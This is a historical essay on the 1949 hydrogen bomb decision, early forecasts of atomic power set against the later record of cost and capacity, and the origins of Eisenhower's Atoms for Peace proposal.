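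Neither annex weighed peaceful uses. The main report mentioned civil purposes only in connection with uranium-233, a fissile material made from thorium. It said a public statement should make clear that the super had no known or foreseen non-military applications. This made the decision simpler than the one about fission, since the country would not lose a source of power or medicine by refusing to build the super. Eight years later the AEC was looking for peaceful uses for thermonuclear explosions.

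### What Truman decided

The AEC commissioners split three to two against an all-out programme. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The committee's advice counted against Oppenheimer at his 1954 security hearing.

The report's recommendation to build more fission weapons fared much better. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the AEC chose Savannah River, South Carolina, and Paducah, Kentucky, as sites for large new plants. It tested a boosted bomb in May 1951. The stockpile grew from about 170 bombs in 1949 to about 840 in 1952.

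The committee had been right to doubt the design it examined in 1949, which never worked. But early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a better one, and the device tested on 1 November 1952 released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The majority judged the Soviet Union less well. It had thought the Russians might not have such a weapon within ten years, but they tested one in November 1955. It was right that an American programme would not deter them, but American restraint might not have stopped them either. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken such restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

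### Deterrence, honesty and complicity

The advisers had good reasons to put weapons first in 1947. The United States had few bombs, its plutonium reactors were failing, and the Soviet Union had rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act also made the common defence the AEC's "paramount objective". If deterrence helped prevent another world war, the committee deserves some of the credit for its work on the fission stockpile.

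The committee's members were honest about atomic power even though nuclear scientists stood to gain from public enthusiasm and the commissioners had given them several political reasons to keep quiet. The charge that they neglected power is only partly fair. A higher priority might have produced a demonstration plant sooner, as Daniels wanted, but it would not have made atomic electricity cheaper than American coal in the early 1950s.

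The charge of complicity is harder to answer. Hewlett and Duncan took their title from a phrase that scientists, generals and commissioners used "to justify, or perhaps to rationalize" the growing arsenal. That doubt is notable because the AEC itself published their history. The committee's case against the super also depended on the arsenal, because both annexes relied on fission bombs for retaliation. The majority estimated that 20 to 100 of these bombs could devastate as much ground as one super, and the committee looked for ways to make more fission bombs in the same report that called the super a possible weapon of genocide.

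The advisers could reply that a fission bomb was small enough to use against an airfield or an army, which was one reason to want battlefield weapons, whereas any use of the super would kill vast numbers of civilians. But this distinction depended on how the armed forces meant to use fission bombs, and an American war plan from the end of 1948 called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities.

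## Forecasts of atomic power compared with the record

In July 1948 the General Advisory Committee told the public that atomic energy would not replace much of the world's existing power supply within twenty years. Two of its members, Oppenheimer and DuBridge, had published fuller timetables under their own names in 1947. Over the next 25 years businessmen, journalists, economists and officials made many other forecasts. Most were about when atomic power would arrive, how much of it there would be or what it would cost, and they were much more accurate about timing than about quantity or cost.

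### Oppenheimer's three stages

On 29 April 1947 Oppenheimer addressed a committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In the published testimony, Oppenheimer (1947), in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, offered "just as a guess" three stages in the development of atomic power:

1. Within five years, and possibly much sooner, someone would demonstrate usable electricity from a reactor.
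2. In about ten years, and certainly in less than twenty, atomic energy might serve special purposes for which cost did not matter, such as a station near the North Pole or the propulsion of ships or rockets.
3. In thirty to fifty years it might supplement the world's general power resources in a substantial way.

The first stage depended on building a hot enough reactor, but Oppenheimer thought the later stages depended mainly on fuel. Breeding would add to the fuel stock only slowly, and he said one could calculate how long this would take from the fundamental constants of physics. He also warned the delegates that any account of what research would bring was "most misleading" unless the speaker added that nobody knew.

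### DuBridge's calculation

DuBridge reached the same estimate of thirty to fifty years that September. He began by noting that 200 tons of uranium-235 would give as much heat as the roughly 600 million tons of coal the United States burned each year.

But the world's mines had been producing only 7 tons of uranium-235 a year, enough to replace about 3 per cent of that coal, and known reserves would last thirty years at that rate. Breeding could stretch the fuel much further, but engineers would need many years to make it work on a large scale and many more to build up a stock of plutonium. DuBridge also expected the armed forces to take most of the plutonium at first.

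A UN report had suggested that a 100,000-kilowatt plant might easily cost 25 million dollars, and DuBridge found it "hard to see how uranium power can ever be very cheap". He thought it would make sense first where the fuel's weight mattered more than its price. With enough money, people and uranium, he thought, the country might have three or four atomic ships within ten years. His colleague Linus Pauling had suggested using a reactor to distil a million gallons of seawater a day for Southern California. DuBridge expected progress to be slow, and pointed out that the steam engine had taken 200 years to reach its present state.

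The two forecasts are not independent, because both men sat on the General Advisory Committee and had seen the same secret reports. The dates they predicted proved more accurate than the reasons they gave. Prospectors found far more uranium than either man expected, and by 1959 Western mines were producing roughly thirty times as much as the whole world had before the war. The enrichment plants that the AEC built for weapons could also supply power stations. Nearly all power reactors have therefore run without breeding. Atomic power still took decades to spread, because companies had to learn to build the stations and electricity suppliers replace their plants slowly.

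### Eight mills against six and a half

The first official cost estimate came out in September 1946, before anyone had designed a working power reactor in detail. Charles Thomas of Monsanto, one of the five consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, led the group that prepared it for Baruch. Time reported that a 75,000-kilowatt station would cost $25 million and that its electricity would cost 23 per cent more than power from coal at $7 a ton. The Spectator's *Power from the Atom* (1946) gave the two costs per kilowatt-hour as 8 mills for atomic power and 6.5 for coal.

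The Spectator found it surprising that atomic power was estimated to cost so little more than power from coal. It assumed that coal would keep getting more expensive and that experience would make reactors cheaper, and concluded that atomic power would soon pay and might become considerably cheaper than coal.

The army's Manhattan District, which ran the bomb project, predicted in 1946 that an experimental power plant would be ready for testing in two years. Time reported that by about 1948 the plant was still far off and Oppenheimer was complaining that "every reactor is always two years off". His committee had contributed to the delay by advising against Daniels's design.

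Soon after the war Conant put a precise question to eight experts at a meeting of American manufacturers. He asked how long it would take to develop an atomic plant of 100,000 kilowatts that could compete with coal at 15 dollars a ton. This was an easy standard, since coal on the East Coast cost about half as much. Time's *Atoms for Horsepower* recorded the answers:

- General Groves expected it to take decades.
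- George Felbeck, whose company ran a uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge, said 15 to 25 years.
- Thomas and the head of an oil research company said ten years, if scientists started at once.
- Crawford Greenewalt of Du Pont, which had built Hanford, called any answer speculation and suggested three years, ten or longer.
- The physicist John Wheeler said three to ten years.
- William Laurence, the journalist, said that it depended.
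- James White of Tennessee Eastman, which had also worked at Oak Ridge, said only "Many Days".

Szilard's method adds the cost of fuel to the other costs of a steam plant. With coal at 15 dollars a ton, it gives a price for electricity of about 12 mills a kilowatt-hour. The Yankee station in Massachusetts started up in 1960 and within a few years was making electricity for roughly 10 mills, so Felbeck's forecast was probably the closest. Of the eight forecasters, the physicist was among the most optimistic and the general was the most pessimistic.

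### Why cheap fuel did not mean cheap electricity

Harry Winne of General Electric, another consultant behind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, thought atomic power was more promising for ships than for public utilities. Time quoted his estimate that fissile material would have to sell at $6,000 a pound to compete with coal at $4 a ton. This agrees with DuBridge's arithmetic, because a pound of uranium-235 replaces about 1,500 tons of coal, which would cost $6,000 at that price.

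With breeding, the fuel could become very cheap. Walter Zinn of the Argonne laboratory estimated that if a reactor could burn all of its uranium, bought at 35 dollars a pound, the fuel for a kilowatt-hour would cost 0.013 mills. Coal cost about 3.5 mills, nearly 300 times as much, according to Time's *Atomic Furnace*. Zinn's figure is right if the plant turns about a quarter of its heat into electricity. But it covers only the fuel, and customers also pay for the reactor, turbines, staff and wires.

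Economists at the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago, examined the full cost of atomic power. *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949) summarised their work on aluminium, cement, steel, railways, home heating and other industries. The economists found that the cost of building the plant mattered far more than the cost of natural uranium or thorium. Since most of the money would already have been spent on construction, they expected the price of electricity from an existing atomic station to stay fairly stable over its lifetime. The full study, Marschak and Schurr's *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (1950), also considered how atomic power would affect the oil, coal and electricity industries.

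Even free electricity would, by itself, have fallen far short of general plenty. Americans spent about 5 billion dollars on electricity in 1950, around 2 per cent of the national income. If reactors had supplied all that electricity free, the country would, by a rough calculation, have been about 2 per cent better off. Any larger gain would have had to come from new uses for cheap power.

### Melted snow and a plastic crystal ball

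Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, was much more hopeful than the university's economists. In 1945 he predicted that a few people working a few hours a day in a central atomic plant would provide a community's heat, light and power at almost no cost. Heat would be plentiful enough to melt snow as it fell. David Dietz, who had promised that a car would run for a year on a pellet of fuel, also expected artificial suns to grow crops indoors and control the weather so well that rain would never stop a baseball game. Neither man had worked out how much a reactor would cost, and Dietz had not accounted for the shielding a reactor in a car would need.

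Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, made nearly the opposite forecast to the American Chemical Society in 1951, while pretending to look into a plastic crystal ball. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Uneasy Marriage Between Science and Society* quotes him as seeing "neither an atomic holocaust nor the golden-age abundance of an atomic age". According to Time's *Plastic Ball*, he predicted that the great cities would still be standing in 2000, though the world would have only narrowly avoided atomic war. Atomic energy would have been a disappointment. Oil and gas would have run out, and cheap solar power would have replaced them and turned seawater into fresh water for the deserts.

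The Christian Science Monitor judged in 1980 that the previous decade had vindicated Conant. He was right about the war, and reasonably right about atomic energy, which supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000 but had brought no golden age. He was wrong about oil and gas, which had not run out. Solar power supplied far less than 1 per cent of electricity in 2000, but by 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent and was among the cheapest sources. As a member of the General Advisory Committee, Conant knew how far away economical reactors were, but this did not help him forecast solar energy, which The Harvard Crimson called a long-standing "pet theory" of his.

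### Lewis Strauss and "too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast came from Lewis Strauss, a banker who had become chairman of the AEC in 1953. In a speech in New York on 16 September 1954, for the twentieth anniversary of the National Association of Science Writers, he listed transmutation, unlimited power and research with tracer atoms among the results of "15 short years", apparently counting from the discovery of fission. He then predicted that his listeners' children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to know of great famines only from history, travel safely and fast by sea and air, and live far longer than their parents. He called this the forecast for an age of peace.

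According to Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, the headline in the next day's *New York Times* was "Abundant Power From Atom Seen". Famines have become rarer and people live longer, but atomic energy had little to do with either.

Supporters of nuclear power have often said that Strauss meant fusion. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, examines their case. In 1980 an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, cited a biographer, former AEC staff and Strauss's son. It argued that Strauss could not name the source of the power because the AEC's fusion programme, Project Sherwood, was still secret. Strauss was enthusiastic about the programme.

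Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this reading. The staff's suggestions for the speech were about current fission work, including the Shippingport station, and the speech itself discussed whether fission power would pay. A few days later, on the radio programme *Meet the Press*, reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles". He replied that he expected electricity to become, like water, too cheap to meter within the lifetimes of his children and grandchildren, and that this might happen soon. Since a pile is a fission reactor, the interview makes it almost certain that he meant fission. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

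Strauss's comparison with water also makes his forecast more plausible. Many New York households paid a fixed charge for water however much they used, and he seems to have meant something similar for electricity. A fixed charge can work if supplying a little more costs almost nothing, and an atomic station, once built, runs on cheap fuel. But customers who pay nothing extra will use more electricity, and the company will have to build more stations to meet the demand.

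The electricity companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion that would make bills harder to explain, and said that utilities would welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one". These companies had an obvious interest in charging for electricity, but the Cowles economists had made the same point about fuel. William Laurence, who heard the speech, wrongly predicted that within ten years nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete with it.

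Strauss had told his audience that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but that he would make some as a private person. James Ramey, a later AEC commissioner, said that nobody took the prediction very seriously. Marks, the AEC's former general counsel, wrote more cautiously in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development* that economical atomic power in 1954 was "still only a prospect", though much more plainly in view than in 1946. In 1957 the economist Richard Tybout made a much smaller promise than Strauss had, telling Congress that atomic power had every prospect of eventually matching the electricity costs of the time (Tybout (1957), in *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*).

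Strauss could also be cautious. In June 1956, when members of Congress wanted the government to build atomic power stations on a large scale, Strauss, still chairman of the AEC, said that the United States was not in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union. *Development of Atom Power* (The Press, 1956) reports that he called existing types of reactor uneconomic and current designs primitive. He was arguing against a spending programme, whereas his 1954 remarks came from an after-dinner speech.

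Corbin Allardice, who directed the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, had also advised him to use the 1954 speech for a warning. Allardice sent him a memo about radioactive fallout thirteen days before the dinner. Allardice (1954) wrote in *National Association of Science Writers Address* that a hydrogen bomb exploded in the right way over Washington might endanger millions of people between there and Philadelphia. He thought the country's leading science writers were a good audience for authoritative information about fallout, and enclosed a draft. The AEC did not publish a general account of this kind of fallout until February 1955.

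### The McKinney panel of 1956

Congress's atomic energy committee asked nine citizens, led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney, to survey the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They interviewed 327 experts and launched fifty special studies. Time's *The Nuclear Revolution* reports that they expected atomic power to be competitive by 1965 and thought atomic capacity might reach 135 million kilowatts by 1980, or 20 per cent of the national total.

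The panel rejected several popular ideas. It said an atomic car would weigh 100,000 pounds, an atomic airliner would need too much shielding, and an atomic locomotive would be no better than a diesel. It was less careful about medicine and shipping. It thought atomic medicine would prolong life so much that people could no longer expect to stop working at 65. It also expected owners of large oil tankers to find atomic power profitable, because tankers spend little time in port (Time), but nobody has built an atomic oil tanker.

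The forecast for 1965 looked accurate at first. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey at a fixed price that made it competitive with coal, and orders followed quickly. In June 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, which got three-quarters of its electricity from coal, ordered two reactors for Alabama after a detailed comparison of costs, according to Resources' *Nuclear Reactions*. But General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost heavily on their fixed-price contracts. They had set their prices low to win a market, and buyers mistook those prices for the cost of a reactor.

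### What the reactors delivered

Oppenheimer had allowed five years, and the experimental breeder in Idaho lit four light bulbs after four years and eight months, on 20 December 1951. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under atomic power in January 1955. Oppenheimer's example of a polar station came true in 1960, when a small reactor began powering an American army base under the ice in northern Greenland. DuBridge had hoped for three or four atomic ships by 1957, and that September the US Navy had two atomic submarines in service and a third nearly ready. Pauling's idea worked in another country, the Soviet Union, where a breeder on the Caspian Sea supplied a city with fresh water from 1973.

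In September 1945, Mark Oliphant predicted atomic power stations within ten years. The Soviet Union connected a 5,000-kilowatt reactor to its grid in June 1954, so he was right if one small station counts. Britain followed in 1956 with the much larger Calder Hall, which also made plutonium for bombs. In the United States, Admiral Hyman Rickover's team had been working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier until the Secretary of Defense cancelled the requirement for it. Time's *Atomic Age New Phase* reported that the AEC revived the project as a power station. This became Shippingport, whose first electricity cost about 64 mills a kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times as much as coal power and eight times Thomas's estimate. The comparison is a little unfair to Thomas, because the station was meant to teach engineers how to build such plants.

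Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity rose quickly for two decades and has since fallen by almost half.

| Year | Approximate share of world electricity |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Well under 1 per cent |
| 1970 | 2 per cent |
| 1980 | 9 per cent |
| 1990 | 17 per cent |
| 2000 | 17 per cent |
| 2010 | 13 per cent |
| 2020 | 10 per cent |
| 2024 | 9 per cent |

Oppenheimer's third stage ran from 1977 to 1997, when nuclear power's share of electricity rose from about 7 per cent to about 17. That is a substantial contribution in the ordinary sense of the word. The share later fell because other sources grew much faster, although reactors generated about as much electricity in 2024 as they ever had.

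The hopeful forecasts were most wrong about cost. In 1979 dollars, American forecasters in the mid-1960s expected a reactor to cost about 290 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, and those in 1973–74 expected 680. Reactors due to open in the mid-1980s were costing about 2,225. They took far longer to build than planned, partly because safety rules became stricter during construction, and forecasters had assumed that experience with small reactors would make much larger ones cheap. Komanoff (1986), in *Unmasking the Myth Brokers*, expected no more than a handful of the fifty-odd reactors finished, cancelled or still under construction after 1982 to produce economical electricity. He was a longtime critic of the industry, but by then its own costs supported his view.

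The two newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024. Mackenzie Investments (2025) puts their cost at more than 30 billion dollars, or 13,600 dollars per kilowatt. Consumer prices have risen about sixteenfold since 1946, so this is about 850 dollars per kilowatt in 1946 dollars, compared with the 333 dollars that Thomas's group expected. If investors want a return of 8 per cent a year, each kilowatt of capacity has to earn 1,088 dollars a year. Running 90 per cent of the time, it produces about 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year, so the charge for capital alone is nearly 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is slightly more than American customers paid on average for delivered electricity in 2024.

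Reactors have been expensive to build in the United States. France built dozens of similar reactors in the 1970s and 1980s at much lower cost, and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. High costs are therefore not inevitable, but even in France nuclear power did not become too cheap to meter.

### Profession, office and the size of the error

In 1972, Clarence Larson's *Atomic Energy in the United States in 1992* predicted that American demand for electricity would at least triple in twenty years and that nuclear power would supply about half of it. Larson was an AEC commissioner and a chemist who had worked on separating uranium during the war and later directed the Oak Ridge laboratory. Because he was both a scientist and an official, his forecast is a good test of whether predictions divided between sober scientists and officials who oversold atomic power.

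Demand grew by a factor of only about 1.8, and nuclear power supplied about 20 per cent of it. Larson's forecast of nuclear output was therefore more than four times too high, because he overestimated both demand and nuclear power's share of it. He also expected 130 million kilowatts of reactors to be running by about 1980, a capacity the United States has never reached. A demonstration breeder at Oak Ridge was due by the same year, but Congress stopped funding it in 1983, before it was built. Larson was right to doubt that fusion would provide competitive electricity in the twentieth century. He also warned that his projections assumed steady growth in demand and no major new sources of energy, and that he was not strongly confident in either assumption.

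| Forecaster | Position at the time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan District, 1946 | Army | Experimental power plant ready for testing in two years | Five years |
| Oppenheimer, 1947 | Physicist, AEC adviser | Demonstration by 1952; special uses by 1957–67; substantial world supply by 1977–97 | 1951; 1955; 7 to 17 per cent of electricity |
| DuBridge, 1947 | Physicist, AEC adviser | Major source in 30 to 50 years, never very cheap | Right on both |
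| Conant, 1951 | Chemist, AEC adviser | A disappointment by 2000 | 17 per cent of electricity, but no golden age |
| Strauss, 1954 | Banker, AEC chairman | Too cheap to meter for the next generation | No country has managed it |
| McKinney panel, 1956 | Citizens advising Congress | 135 million US kilowatts by 1980 | About 52 million |
| AEC, 1962 | Government agency | 40 million US kilowatts by 1980 | About 52 million |
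| Larson, 1972 | Chemist, AEC commissioner | Half of US electricity by 1992 | About 20 per cent |

Profession does not explain the pattern. Wheeler, a physicist, was too optimistic about cost, and Groves, a soldier, was not. Official position explains a little more, since the AEC had a duty to promote atomic power and its commissioners made two of the worst forecasts. Yet the agency's 1962 forecast for 1980 was too low. By 1974, after a decade of rapid reactor orders, it expected the United States to have about a thousand large reactors by 2000, when the country actually had 104. American nuclear capacity grew from 926,000 kilowatts in 1965 to 47 million in 1977, according to Science for the People's *The Dollars and Cents of Nuclear Power*, and forecasters assumed that such growth would continue.

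The accuracy of a forecast depended more on its subject than on who made it. Forecasts of the first reactor or the first atomic ship were usually right to within a few years, because they depended on engineers solving known problems with government money. Forecasts of price and quantity also depended on interest rates, safety rules, the cost of coal and the demand for electricity, and physicists knew no more about these than anyone else. Oppenheimer and DuBridge did well partly because they gave wide ranges for quantity and promised nothing about price. The best-known forecasts are also a biased sample, since writers still quote Strauss because he was so wrong, while hardly anyone remembers the correct forecasts by the editors of *Electrical World*.

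## Atoms for Peace: how a campaign of warning became a promise

Nine months before Strauss spoke of electricity too cheap to meter, President Eisenhower put peaceful atomic energy at the centre of American publicity. But his administration had spent most of 1953 preparing a campaign to warn Americans how dangerous the arms race was becoming.

### The panel's case for candour

In April 1952 Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, asked five consultants to reexamine American policy in the stalled UN disarmament talks. Oppenheimer chaired the panel. The other members were the engineer Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and two former State Department officials. Hewlett and Holl, in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, follow the panel's report from its completion in January 1953 to Eisenhower's speech that December.

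The panel saw no prospect of a real settlement with the Soviet Union and recommended leaving the UN talks. The Soviet Union might always have fewer bombs than the United States, but it could soon have as many as the United States had a few years earlier. Within five or ten years it would have enough to destroy American society beyond hope of recovery, and a larger American stockpile would not prevent that. Few people understood this, even inside the government, because nearly all the figures were secret. The panel thought Americans were complacent rather than hysterical. Its first recommendation was that the government tell them how many weapons there were and how fast the number was growing.

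Oppenheimer made the same case that summer in *Foreign Affairs*. He compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. America's twenty-thousandth bomb, he wrote, would be little comfort once the Russians had their two-thousandth. He meant the numbers only as an illustration, but by the end of 1961 the American and Soviet stockpiles held roughly 22,000 and 2,500 weapons. Secrecy prevented him from discussing the hydrogen bomb, which was the panel's main reason for alarm.

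### Operation Candor

Eisenhower liked the first recommendation. A week after his election in November 1952, an AEC official had told him at a golf club in Georgia that the first thermonuclear test had wiped out an island. Eisenhower replied that the country did not need to build enough destructive power "to destroy everything". But he also valued secrecy, because it kept the Russians guessing. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, objected that a frank account would frighten people rather than reassure them.

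The plan, known as Operation Candor, soon called for telling the public less. In May a committee working for the National Security Council proposed withholding the number of American weapons and describing only their growing power, perhaps in square miles of destruction. It did want to tell the public that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of bombs within two years and over a thousand not many years later. This was a good forecast, as the Soviet stockpile reached about 200 in 1955 and 1,000 in 1959. On 27 May Eisenhower decided that officials should say only "atomic weapons" in public and never mention thermonuclear ones.

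The campaign also had a Cold War purpose from the start. A memorandum of 22 July, described in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat*, argued that Americans did not fully understand Soviet power or the dangers of atomic war. Eisenhower assigned the opening speech to C. D. Jackson, a magazine executive who advised him on psychological warfare. By early September Jackson had planned seven television programmes with help from friends in advertising. According to a press report from that month, preserved by the CIA as *The Cabinet*, the President was to begin the series by revealing secret information about both countries' atomic positions.

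The programmes ended because the plan leaked and officials contradicted one another about a Soviet test on 12 August that had involved some thermonuclear fuel. One official announced that the Soviet Union could deliver the most destructive weapon ever made to targets in the United States, while Wilson thought the Soviets were three or four years behind. On 7 October Eisenhower ordered officials to clear any statement about thermonuclear weapons with Strauss, who had been working privately against Candor. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that he did not intend to disclose details of American atomic strength, and the press concluded that Candor was dead.

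### From "no way out" to a pool of uranium

Jackson also found that however he approached the speech, it became a story of mass destruction. Eisenhower, who did not want to scare the country to death, complained in July that the drafts contained only a Soviet attack and an American counterattack, "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end", as quoted by johnw in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*.

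Johnw asks whether the gloom came from a defect in the drafts or from the situation they described. It came mostly from the situation. The panel had found no way out, and had recommended better air defences, closer consultation with allies and better communication with Moscow. These measures were sensible but would not make a stirring end to a speech.

Eisenhower found his ending while on holiday in Denver in August. On 10 September he had an aide, Robert Cutler, put to Strauss and Jackson the idea that the United States and the Soviet Union each give the United Nations "X Kilograms" of fissile material for peaceful uses. Cutler added in his memorandum that X could be an amount the United States could spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match.

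Strauss was unenthusiastic because both countries would still have plenty of weapons and an aggressor might seize the pool. In a memorandum of 17 September, summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities (1953)*, he advised that the idea deserved study but was impractical for the time being, because nobody knew how much material the Soviet Union had.

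He then drew up a much stricter plan of his own. All uranium and thorium mines would close for ten years. Each country would shut down every plutonium reactor but one, which it would keep to make radioisotopes for research. Each would also deliver a fixed amount of fissile material every month to a "World Atomic Power Administration". The administration would dilute the material and store it in underground tanks, perhaps on Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, and despite its name would not produce any power.

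In late October Jackson began drafting a speech for the UN General Assembly. He took grim statistics from about a dozen Candor drafts and the pool proposal from Strauss. On 6 November he read a second draft aloud to Eisenhower. Wilson and his deputy attacked the fifth draft, which the Eisenhower Foundation's *Draft of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Address to the United Nations* describes as a Top Secret text covered in handwritten changes. Eisenhower reviewed the sixth on 3 December, five days before the speech. The same day, after learning that a former congressional aide had accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, he ordered "a blank wall" between all secret information and Oppenheimer, who had chaired the panel that called for candour.

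By then, the plan was for the pool's fissile material to fuel reactors instead of sitting in tanks, and it no longer called for closing mines and plutonium reactors. Eisenhower promised more than Strauss had and asked less of governments.

### What Eisenhower told the United Nations

By a rough count, greetings take up 15 per cent of *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953) and the warning another 30 per cent. General diplomacy and the peaceful proposal split the rest about equally.

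The warning contained much of the panel's argument. Eisenhower said that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions, and that its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He said that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually learn to make such weapons. He also warned that a large lead in numbers could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack, and that no amount of spending on defence could make any country's cities completely safe. But he did not say how many bombs the United States had or mention radioactive fallout.

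Eisenhower turned from warning to promise immediately after saying that American retaliation would lay an aggressor's land waste. To stop there, he said, would be to accept that two "atomic colossi" must threaten each other for ever. He offered no evidence that the danger would pass, but said that his country wanted to be constructive. After a long passage on Germany, Austria and Korea, he said that it was not enough to take the weapon away from soldiers, and that it had to go to people who could adapt it to peaceful purposes.

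Franck's committee had expected the benefits of atomic energy to come after nations agreed on control, and Lilienthal's board had used them to make control attractive. Eisenhower proposed sharing the benefits first, hoping this would make agreement on control easier later.

Only about 120 words of the speech deal with what people would gain. Experts would apply atomic energy to farming and medicine, and provide "abundant electrical energy" in parts of the world that were short of it. Eisenhower said that peaceful power was "no dream of the future", because the capability already existed. He was right about the physics. The breeder in Idaho had been generating electricity for two years, and a prototype submarine engine had run at full power that summer. But nobody had shown that atomic power could pay. Eisenhower asked who could doubt that scientists with enough fissile material would soon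 make it universal and economic, although the government's own General Advisory Committee had publicly doubted it in 1948.

### How the fuel bank would work

Governments would give natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and allocate it to peaceful projects, so a country without an enrichment plant could get fuel for a reactor. The contributions would leave less material for bombs, and rival governments would get some practice working together.

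The early contributions would be small, but Eisenhower considered it a great virtue that the bank could open without a worldwide system of inspection. This made the proposal easier to accept than the Atomic Development Authority of 1946, which would have taken over every dangerous plant. It also made the proposal much weaker, because a government could give the bank a hundred kilograms and then make another thousand for itself. In *Atomic Control Plan*, a State Department memorandum written three weeks after the speech, Bowie (1953) wrote that complete control would have to cover the production, storage and use of atomic materials. The bank would have covered only the storage and use of whatever governments chose to give it.

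The size of the contributions mattered a good deal. Suppose a bomb needs 10 kilograms of fissile material, and the United States has 12,000 kilograms and the Soviet Union 1,200. The United States could then make 1,200 bombs and the Soviet Union 120, close to the numbers they had at the end of 1953.

| Contribution | American bombs left | Soviet bombs left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 120 | 10 to 1 |
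| 600 kilograms each | 1,140 | 60 | 19 to 1 |
| 5 per cent each | 1,140 | 114 | 10 to 1 |
| 1,800 kilograms American, 600 Soviet | 1,020 | 60 | 17 to 1 |

An equal contribution of 600 kilograms uses up a twentieth of the American stockpile and half of the Soviet one. In general, if the larger stockpile is *A*, the smaller is *B* and each side gives *x*, then (*A* − *x*)/(*B* − *x*) is greater than *A*/*B*. With these stockpiles, the ratio of American to Soviet material grows as long as the United States gives less than ten times as much as the Soviet Union. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

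Sixty bombs could still ruin American cities, which was the panel's point about the limits of a numerical lead. But a small force is easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so the Soviet Union had good reason to object to equal shares. In the speech, Eisenhower left the ratio to be settled in private talks.

Soviet leaders first replied by asking for a promise never to use atomic weapons. In 1954 they raised a better objection, that spreading power reactors might increase the world's supply of bomb material.

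### Geneva, the new agency and the growing arsenal

In August 1954 Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act to let the government share reactor technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) calls this a remarkable shift after years of secrecy. The United States began to train foreign scientists, release large amounts of research and help other countries build reactors.

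The programme's main public event was a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, where about 1,400 delegates from 73 countries exchanged more than a thousand papers. Much of the material had been secret until then, including the chemistry of extracting plutonium from used fuel. The Americans flew in a small working reactor and let visitors look down through the water at its blue glow. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, the conference's president, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within twenty years, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant.

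Countries approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, and it began work the following year. The United States offered the agency's fuel bank 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The bank was little used because countries could get fuel directly from the United States, often on generous terms and with less delay. The agency's most important role, as an inspector, came later.

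By the end of the decade the United States had agreements on atomic cooperation with around forty countries. It offered to pay up to $350,000 towards a research reactor, which produces neutrons and radioisotopes but no electricity. It exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to some thirty countries, mostly as fuel for such reactors. At 25 kilograms per bomb, that was enough for about a thousand bombs, although it was spread among many sites. The Soviet Union exported another 11 tons. Many recipients had hoped for electricity but usually received research equipment.

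The US arsenal grew from about 1,200 weapons at the end of 1953 to about 18,600 at the end of 1960. Its total explosive power rose roughly 280-fold, from 73 million tons of TNT to about 20,500 million. Compared with this buildup, very little material went into the bank.

### Arms control, propaganda or influence

There is some evidence that Eisenhower was sincere. He told the AEC's messenger in 1952 that he worried about the power of the new weapons, long before the campaign began. C. D. Jackson wrote in a 1955 letter, summarised by the Eisenhower Foundation, that the pool had been Eisenhower's own idea. Eisenhower wrote to Jackson on 31 December 1953 that work on the proposal should begin immediately, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*.

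Martin Medhurst, who studies political speeches, has argued since the 1980s that the address was a carefully designed Cold War move. In his reading, Eisenhower described American strength to warn the Soviet Union, and his peaceful proposal forced its leaders to accept or look hostile to peace. The historian Kenneth Osgood, in *Total Cold War* (2006), places the speech in a long propaganda campaign that made the build-up of nuclear weapons easier for the public to tolerate.

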